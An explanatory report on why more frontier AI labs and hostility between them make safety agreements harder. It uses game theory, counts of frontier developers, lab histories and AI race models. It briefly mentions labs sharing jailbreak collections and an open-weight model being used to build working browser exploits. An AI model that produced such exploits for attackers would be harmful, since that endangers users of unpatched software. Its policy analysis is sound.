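# Why Many AI Labs and a Hostile Public Debate Make Safety Agreements Harder

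## What would AI developers have to agree on, and what counts as failure?

Frontier developers, also called labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of their leaders and employees believe that a lab that slows down alone to make its models safer loses ground to rivals that keep going. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement to that effect, and Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

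Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for handling catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others trained and released poorly protected systems, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if its own safeguards fell short. It replaced that promise in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that this argument was its main justification. If the argument is right, one careful company cannot protect the public on its own. Developers would instead need a safety agreement, meaning any arrangement, legally binding or not, in which two or more of them accept the same limit, test, disclosure or pace for the sake of safety.

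The claim has weak spots. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that coming first is not always worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. Labs also sometimes slow down alone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other labs to do the same. Anthropic could evidently manage a six-week delay alone, but it might not manage six months, and a lab would most want others to join it in a delay that long.

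### From sharing information to a pause

Agreements differ in how much they require of a lab, and sharing information requires the least. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director (Meserole, 2026). Those firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and newly dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. A lab that shares such information gives away little of commercial value and gets useful information in return.

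Agreeing to common tests is a bigger commitment for labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint safety testing among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk. If every lab ran the same test of whether a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, a lab with a bad result could no longer point to a gentler test of its own.

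Outside audits go further, because they give people from outside the company access to its work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check the training process as well as the finished model. As a precedent, he cited bank regulators, who sometimes station supervisors inside a bank.

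The remaining kinds of agreement apply to the product itself. Under a condition for release, labs would hold back any model that crossed a capability threshold until its safeguards were strong enough for that level of capability. For example, they might agree not to release a model that can break into well-defended computer systems until outside testers had tried and failed to get it to do so.

A limit on pace restricts a lab even when no model has failed a test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. One form of it is a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November 2026, although its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), took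 the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and that the company may lengthen it. A wait that one company imposes on itself is a unilateral commitment, which would become a safety agreement once a second developer accepted it too.

A pause, in which labs stop training more capable models for a time, is the most demanding agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic openly asked for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together. Axios reported that it was the first frontier lab to do so. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can want a pause mechanism to exist and still oppose using it now, so the two positions are compatible, though only just.

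### When a missing agreement is a failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that the parties themselves consider worse than one they could have reached by acting together. Many cases where no agreement exists do not meet that definition.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so labs would have had no good use for the extra time. A lab leader who kept training because he believed this was disagreeing with the pause, not failing to coordinate on it. Neither better enforcement nor warmer relations with his rivals would have produced a pause unless he changed his mind. Developers can also disagree honestly after they sign an agreement. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. If so, two labs could sign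 the same condition for release and each come to believe that the other had broken it.

Other refusals are in the refuser's own interest. Suppose a speed limit would let a follower catch up with the leader. Without the limit, the leader's position is worth 5 and the follower's 1; with it, each is worth 4. The total rises from 6 to 8, but the leader loses by signing and so has good reason to refuse. Askell and colleagues note that bargaining can solve such cases if the parties can redistribute the gains. Here, any transfer of more than 1 and less than 3 from the follower to the leader would leave both better off than without the limit. If no such transfer is possible, the two have a conflict of interest, and calling it a coordination failure would obscure that.

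These cases are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a lab that profits from rushing has an incentive to claim that it doubts the risk or to blame its competitors.

The definition also leaves out the public's interests. A price war is a coordination failure for the shops but benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from cooperating to avoid price wars. Askell and colleagues put a race to cut corners on safety in a different category, with pollution, because the race could leave safety below both what is best for society and what the companies would prefer.

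Papers define "coordination failure" slightly differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as the standard example, whereas *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coordination failure from deliberate defection and free-riding. The broader definition is more useful for AI labs because nobody knows in advance which of these mechanisms is affecting them.

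### Two games and two remedies

Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each can either be careful or rush. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to A and the second what it is worth to B. The numbers are illustrative. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

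If developer B is careful, developer A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reduces this structure to two inequalities: each player gets more by defecting (here, rushing) than by cooperating, but players get more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

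Trust would not make either lab careful, because if A were certain that B would be careful, A would gain the most by rushing. Enforcement helps by changing the payoffs. A fine of 3 on any lab that rushes reduces the payoff of 5 to 2 and the payoff of 1 to −2, so care becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does. But someone has to detect the rushing and collect the fine, and labs are badly placed to do that for each other. Felstead argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating even where cooperation would be demonstrably beneficial, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination on pace would need government support.

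Repeated interaction can partly substitute for fines in deterring developers from breaking an agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the standard result that a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, but players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end can sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. This depends on there being enough later rounds in which to retaliate. Askell and colleagues observe that if AI progress became very rapid, development might be more like a single round.

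In an assurance game the payoffs differ in only two places:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual care is now worth 4, and rushing past a careful rival only 3, perhaps because both labs believe that a rushed system could cause a disaster that would hurt its maker too. A does best to be careful if B is careful and to rush if B rushes, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so being careful is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

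These labs don't need the threat of a fine to be careful, but each needs reason to believe the other will be careful too. Talking may help. In the stag hunt, a similar game, a player who announces a cooperative move and is understood can persuade the other to cooperate. Such announcements are less credible with the payoffs above, because even a lab that plans to rush does better if its rival is careful (3 rather than 1), so it has a motive to promise falsely. That is one reason to want evaluators inside the companies, which Amodei regards as the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

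Axios described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's policy fits the assurance game better, since it includes commitments that apply only where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, likewise found that the industry's proposals for a slowdown depended on mutual action. Statements like these are poor evidence of which game the labs are in, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals slow down and would say much the same things. Only a lab's conduct after its rivals had held back would show which game it was in.

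Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that every change to payoffs or expectations that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, though not every solution to the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Someone unsure which of the two games AI developers are playing should therefore prefer enforcement if it is available.

Having more labs mainly makes an agreement harder to enforce, because there are more companies to watch and more potential holdouts, meaning developers that stay outside the agreement and can gain from the restraint of those inside. A hostile public debate mainly lowers *p*. This division is rough, and a finer breakdown shows where it fails.

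### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues generalise the sum that A did above. A lab should cooperate when the average payoff from cooperating, given its estimate of what the other will do, exceeds the average payoff from defecting. Each quantity in that comparison yields one condition that makes cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the lab thinks it probable that the others will cooperate.
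- Shared upside: it expects a lot from everyone's cooperating.
- Low exposure: it would lose little if it cooperated and the others did not.
- Low advantage: it would gain little by defecting while the others cooperated.
- Shared downside: it expects a bad result if everyone defects.

Each additional lab makes it harder to trust that all the others will be careful. Suppose A faces seven rivals in the assurance game instead of one, needs all of them to be careful, and gives each an independent 90 per cent chance of being so. The chance that all seven will be careful is 48 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent A requires, so A rushes even though it thinks each rival will probably be careful. A careful lab is also more exposed, because more rivals might overtake it.

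The effect of more labs on advantage depends on how close the newcomers are to the lead. Askell and colleagues argue that close frontrunners make cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety may then be enough to change the order. A tenth lab that trails far behind makes very little difference. Adding labs may even make shared downside a stronger reason to cooperate. If a rush among ten labs is more dangerous than a rush between two, which researchers study with mathematical race models, then all ten have more reason to prevent it.

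Hostility also damages trust first, and distrust tends to spread, because a company that sees another trust it less has reason to trust that company less in return. The problem is worse in real agreements than in the tables, because cooperation comes in degrees and outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab is keeping its word. A company can fall short without meaning to, and a hostile rival is unlikely to assume it was an accident.

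Enmity between developers also increases their exposure, which is how much they lose by being careful while a rival rushes ahead. Race models define enmity as how much worse a developer rates a rival's safe success than its own, so greater enmity makes losing worse. Suppose that in the assurance game A comes to dislike B so much that A's payoff from being careful while B rushes ahead falls from 0 to −2. A must then be more than 75 per cent sure that B will be careful before care makes sense, up from 50 per cent.

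Hostility can also reduce the shared benefit of cooperating and increase the advantage of defecting. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the mistaken beliefs that hinder cooperation, and the assurance table shows how much harm it can do. If A subtracts half of B's payoff from its own, mutual care is worth 2 to A, rushing while B is careful is worth 3, being careful while B rushes is worth −1.5, and mutual rushing is worth 0.5. Rushing is then A's better choice whatever B does. If B's leaders feel the same way about A, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance is no longer enough and the labs need someone to enforce the deal.

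## How many frontier developers are there, and why do new ones appear?

In the example above, one lab had to trust seven rivals. In late 2026, a leading lab had two, six, or at least twelve rivals, depending on how "frontier developer" is defined.

### Three ways to count

The narrowest count includes only the labs whose models lead the field. In the autumn of 2026, three labs held first place, alone or jointly, on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from several evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead in September. Google took it on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), but by 18 November it was third behind the other two (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Another index can give a different count. On the research organisation Epoch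 AI's index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top in October, with Google just behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

OpenAI led alone in 2023. Its GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from that March, and no later model has led for even four months. The best guide to who led in 2020 is model size. OpenAI's GPT-3, published that year, had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its type.

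The list of leaders changes quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best model ranked tenth and that industry insiders doubted the company could catch up. Eight weeks later, Google's best model ranked first. If the leading labs had signed an agreement in early September, they would probably have left Google out.

A broader count includes every lab whose best public model matches what the leader could do six months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was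 177 days behind, so Amazon only just qualifies.

Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, very likely qualify too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows that by mid-July Moonshot had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best public model on the Intelligence Index at the start of June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked both Meta and SpaceX above Moonshot. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that makes seven labs. The Chinese company Z.ai, one place below Moonshot in September, may be an eighth. At the end of 2023, OpenAI would have been the only lab on the list, because no other lab had caught up with GPT-4, then nine months old.

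Regulators often prefer a measure they can apply before anyone tests a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the chipmaker Nvidia. Epoch's later data add Alibaba, so at least 13 developers had crossed the threshold by late 2026. Three of them, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection, had crossed it by the end of 2023. None had in 2020, when even models trained with a hundredth as many operations were rare. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives two different counts of models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020, 2 and 11, compared with more than 40 for 2023.

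| | 2020 | End of 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that led on capability | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Labs within about six months of the leader | 1 | 1 | at least 7 |
| Labs that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 3 | at least 13 |

Counting the developers that have trained a model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the easiest method to write into law, but the worst guide to which developers matter. The count can only rise, so it still includes Inflection, most of whose staff went to Microsoft in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, which would leave DeepSeek out of the count. Yet V4 Pro scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which took roughly seven times as much computing power. The frontier has also moved well past the threshold. Epoch projected that there would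 be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found a lag of four months for the period from January 2026. Open-weight developers have therefore stayed within a few months of closed ones on general capability, but have not caught up.

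Open-weight models are further behind on cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

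The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate. If it is, some of the seven labs in the table are further behind the leader than their scores suggest.

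A lag measured in months also doesn't show how fast the leaders are improving. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index rose by 14 points a year after that. Anthropic's best score then rose from 161 in June 2026 to 174 in November, which *The Epoch Brief* called a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is about 31 points a year. A lab four months behind would trail by about 5 points at the older rate and 10 at the newer one.

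These figures cover public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a lab deciding whether it can risk slowing down would want to know about those models.

### Labs founded out of distrust

OpenAI began as a rival to Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, then perhaps the most admired AI research company. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence of motive than a press release, although Altman was writing to a rich potential donor who already worried about Google.

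Money is a poor explanation for OpenAI's founding, because the organization started as a non-profit and offered its donors no return. Talent was the scarce resource, and on the day of the launch Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make the recruits large counteroffers. Money became decisive later. Musk left the board in early 2018 after a dispute over control, and that December he told OpenAI's leaders that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

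Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Distrust fits this account better than money, since the founders already had senior jobs at a leading lab. Anthropic's success also depended on its founders' expertise. They included some of the main builders of GPT-3, and few other dissatisfied employees could have made a competitive model.

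Musk's reasons for founding xAI in March 2023 are harder to separate. The following month he said that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct and that he would build an AI that sought the truth. He had also just signed an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of stronger models for six months. Sincere alarm could explain both the letter and the company, but so could a wish to catch up with labs that had started earlier. Access to money explains what happened next better than his motives do. xAI raised $6 billion in one round in 2024, which very few of OpenAI's critics could have done.

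The clearest evidence of distrust comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. In a 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to work on a single product, free from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave the company $1 billion within about three months, largely because of its founders' reputations. Safe Superintelligence does not appear in any of the three counts above.

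Talent and money better explain the founding of Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, launched in 2025. When she left OpenAI, she said she wanted time for her own exploration, and she made no public complaint about the company. Her start-up raised $2 billion before it had a product. In November 2026 it released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Google's newest model had scored 61 two days earlier. A small model is not a fair test of what the company can do, but neither of these well-funded start-ups had yet shown the public a frontier model.

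Distrust explains why people left labs better than it explains which labs reached the frontier. Of the seven labs within six months of the lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now inside SpaceX) grew out of distrust of another lab. Google, Meta and Amazon were already giant companies, and Moonshot was a venture-funded start-up in a country with its own market for AI. Still, the number of labs and the hostility among them are not independent causes of failed agreements, because distrust of Google added one lab and distrust of OpenAI helped to add two more.

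### Other ways in

Open-weight models lower the cost of entry, because a newcomer can download one and train it further. They have also improved greatly relative to closed models. In the summer of 2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9 on four tests, while OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that by 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and described the open-weight field as far more crowded.

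A company that only adapts other developers' models is not a frontier developer, because it depends on their next release. It can become one if it learns to train its own models. Meanwhile, it can keep using the models it has downloaded, even if the original developer later signs an agreement not to release such models.

Newcomers can also learn from a rival's closed model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had time to use its answers in the last stages of training but hardly enough to build a large model from scratch. Distilling older models could have helped for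 longer.

Governments fund some new developers to avoid depending on foreign companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Such programmes have so far added few labs near the frontier. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by early 2024, industry alone developed 71 and government institutions developed 2.

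Large companies can enter more easily because they already own the computers. Amazon, one of the biggest cloud providers, could train Ergo without first persuading investors to pay for a data centre. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute, which would leave plenty for other companies to use or rent, at least in principle.

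### What keeps developers out

Cost is the most obvious barrier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so the total overstates what a newcomer needs. A follower can also save money by using methods others have already worked out, as DeepSeek's modest training run suggests. High costs are probably a bigger obstacle to taking the lead than to joining the group six months behind it.

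The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which makes it harder for them to make up for the shortage by spending more. Yet Moonshot was only 93 days behind in December 2026. Chip controls may have helped to keep Chinese labs from taking the lead, but a long pause would still have to include those labs.

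Mergers reduce the number of frontier developers. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, in April 2023, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff the next year. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors discussed a much bigger merger, with Anthropic, in November 2023, just after they dismissed Altman. The two companies did not merge, and they were competitors and two of the three leading labs in autumn 2026.

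### Which count matters for which agreement?

A longer pause would have to include more labs. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped for three months while everyone else continued at the leaders' recent pace, Moonshot would roughly catch up by the end. Amazon would do the same within six months, so a pause of that length would have to cover all seven labs and perhaps Z.ai. The other labs might slow down without newer models to learn from, in which case a pause among three labs could last somewhat longer before others caught up. Nobody has tested whether they would slow down, and a lab asked to give up its lead is unlikely to rely on it.

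A condition for release has to apply to every developer whose model crosses the danger threshold, even one far behind the leaders. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models on cybersecurity when Epoch used it to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Even if the leading labs had all agreed to hold back models with that ability, anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.3.

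Outside audits and common tests are useful even if some labs don't take part, because each lab that accepts them reveals something about its own models. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must take part, provided that regulators can add a lab that falls just below it, such as DeepSeek. Two labs are enough for sharing information. If they exchange the jailbreaks they have found, both can fix their models, even if the other eleven developers above the European threshold never join.

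## Is a race with more developers less safe?

Without a binding agreement, each lab decides how much speed to give up for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of that decision. In the model, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely, and so does greater enmity between the teams. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see which assumptions produce these results.

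### A race for a single prize

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

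Every team rates a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. It rates a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. Team A is the most capable and leads team B, the next most capable, by Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to B, because that is the chance that B's AI works. Letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B therefore prefers to overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A can stay ahead with a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, or with complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. Going lower would only add risk, since A wins anyway.

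For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.4. If A chose 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning would be worth more to B than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

Once capabilities are fixed, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so a team far behind them changes nothing. Adding teams increases the danger because the top two are then more likely to be close. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the average gap with *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

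The chance that the lead exceeds any value *d* is (1 − *d*)^*n*. Adding up those chances from *d* = 0 to *d* = *e* and dividing by *e* gives the winner's average safety:

expected safety = (1 − (1 − *e*)^(*n*+1)) / (*e*(*n* + 1))

This matches the formula for the risk of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues derive, with µ set to 1. At *e* = 1, expected safety is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. At *e* = 0.5, it is 0.58 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Halving the enmity among five teams from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises expected safety about as much as cutting the number of teams to two. When enmity is high, the formula is close to 1/(*e*(*n* + 1)), so halving *e* has the same effect as halving *n* + 1, here from 6 to 3.

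Each additional team also lowers expected safety by less than the one before. At *e* = 1, a third team lowers it from 0.33 to 0.25, but an eighth lowers it only from 0.125 to 0.11. With seven labs near the frontier, as in late 2026, persuading one to leave would improve safety little unless it was one of the top two.

The risk levels themselves are much less informative than these comparisons, because they depend heavily on µ, and nobody knows the right value of µ for AI. A high µ means that capability differs a lot between teams and that cutting precautions gains a team relatively little. With *e* = 1, raising µ from 1 to 5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 19 per cent for two teams and from 83 to 39 per cent for five.

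### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, or does not know even that. Ignorance of one's own capability sounds odd, but they had in mind a field in which nobody knew how hard the goal was. With µ = 1, their formulas give these levels of expected safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
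|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Everyone's | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The race is safest when teams know nothing, because no team can tell whether a small cut in safety would put it in front.

An extra team can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut corners in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. AI labs may partly fit this case, because they can see how rivals' public models score but not what rivals have built and kept private. However, the exception also requires capability to matter much more than caution. Three labs took turns in first place within one autumn, which suggests that the gaps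 in capability are not large.

Secrecy might therefore make a race safer when it covers labs' capabilities, but probably not when it covers their conduct. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race between two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, while the risk of a disaster that would ruin both grows. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither advances past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival stood still. If they learn of a stop too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. An evaluator could confirm that a lab had slowed down without publishing how capable its models were, which would fit both this result and the earlier one about capabilities.

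Fudenberg and Koh add that their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. The argument requires instant detection and complete confidence that every rival is rational, and neither is a safe assumption with seven labs.

### Why one careless team is enough

Real companies may not calculate their best response to every rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that teams copy whatever has worked well for others. In the model, a careful team pays a small cost and advances at normal speed, while a careless team advances *s* times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A careless team loses everything with probability *p*.

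Suppose first that the prize is close and far larger than the income teams earn along the way. If every team is careless, the race ends *s* times as fast, which multiplies the average return per round by *s*, but each team keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Teams therefore do better all being careful than all being careless if (1 − *p*)*s* < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the threshold for *p* is 0.33, whatever the number of teams.

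Careful behaviour spreads among *N* teams, however, only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. At the same speed, that threshold is 0.78 for two teams and 0.94 for five. When *p* is between 0.33 and that threshold, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, yet carelessness takes over. Going from two teams to five widens this dilemma zone by more than a third.

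The mechanism is simpler than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Careful teams get a share of the prize only if every team is careful, because a single careless team finishes first and takes the whole prize. A larger group is more likely to include a careless team.

If the prize is far off, everyday income matters more and careful teams usually prevail. They can prevail even when the risk is so low that everyone would gain from moving faster, and adding teams makes that problem worse too. In this model, adding teams widens the gap between what is good for each team and what is good for all of them, but this does not always increase the danger. Anyone who thinks powerful AI is decades away can accept the model and worry much less about the number of labs.

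In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player version of this race. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference to how often they played unsafely. Players were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had, and possibly also when they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the effect of falling behind was statistically fragile. If that effect is real, more labs could mean more unsafe choices, because every lab except the leader is behind, which makes six labs in a race among seven but only one in a race between two.

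The experiment had only two players, so it could not test that. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran races with three to five players in *Humans Are More Diverse*, but the players were AI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated its payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

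### When fewer firms help, and when poorer firms don't

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is enormously valuable, but unsafe AGI could be a catastrophe for everyone. In the model, if more firms split the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

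A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that a firm can expect to lose from achieving AGI, but firms race anyway because one that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster. The university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda on the firms' reasoning: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

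The same critical number of firms determines whether restricting resources backfires. Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are more firms than this number, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a restriction helps. When there are fewer, firms use part of any extra resources for safety, so a restriction makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This advice is awkward for a government that controls chip exports but has no policy on the number of labs. Whether three leaders or seven close competitors exceed the critical number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody has measured either.

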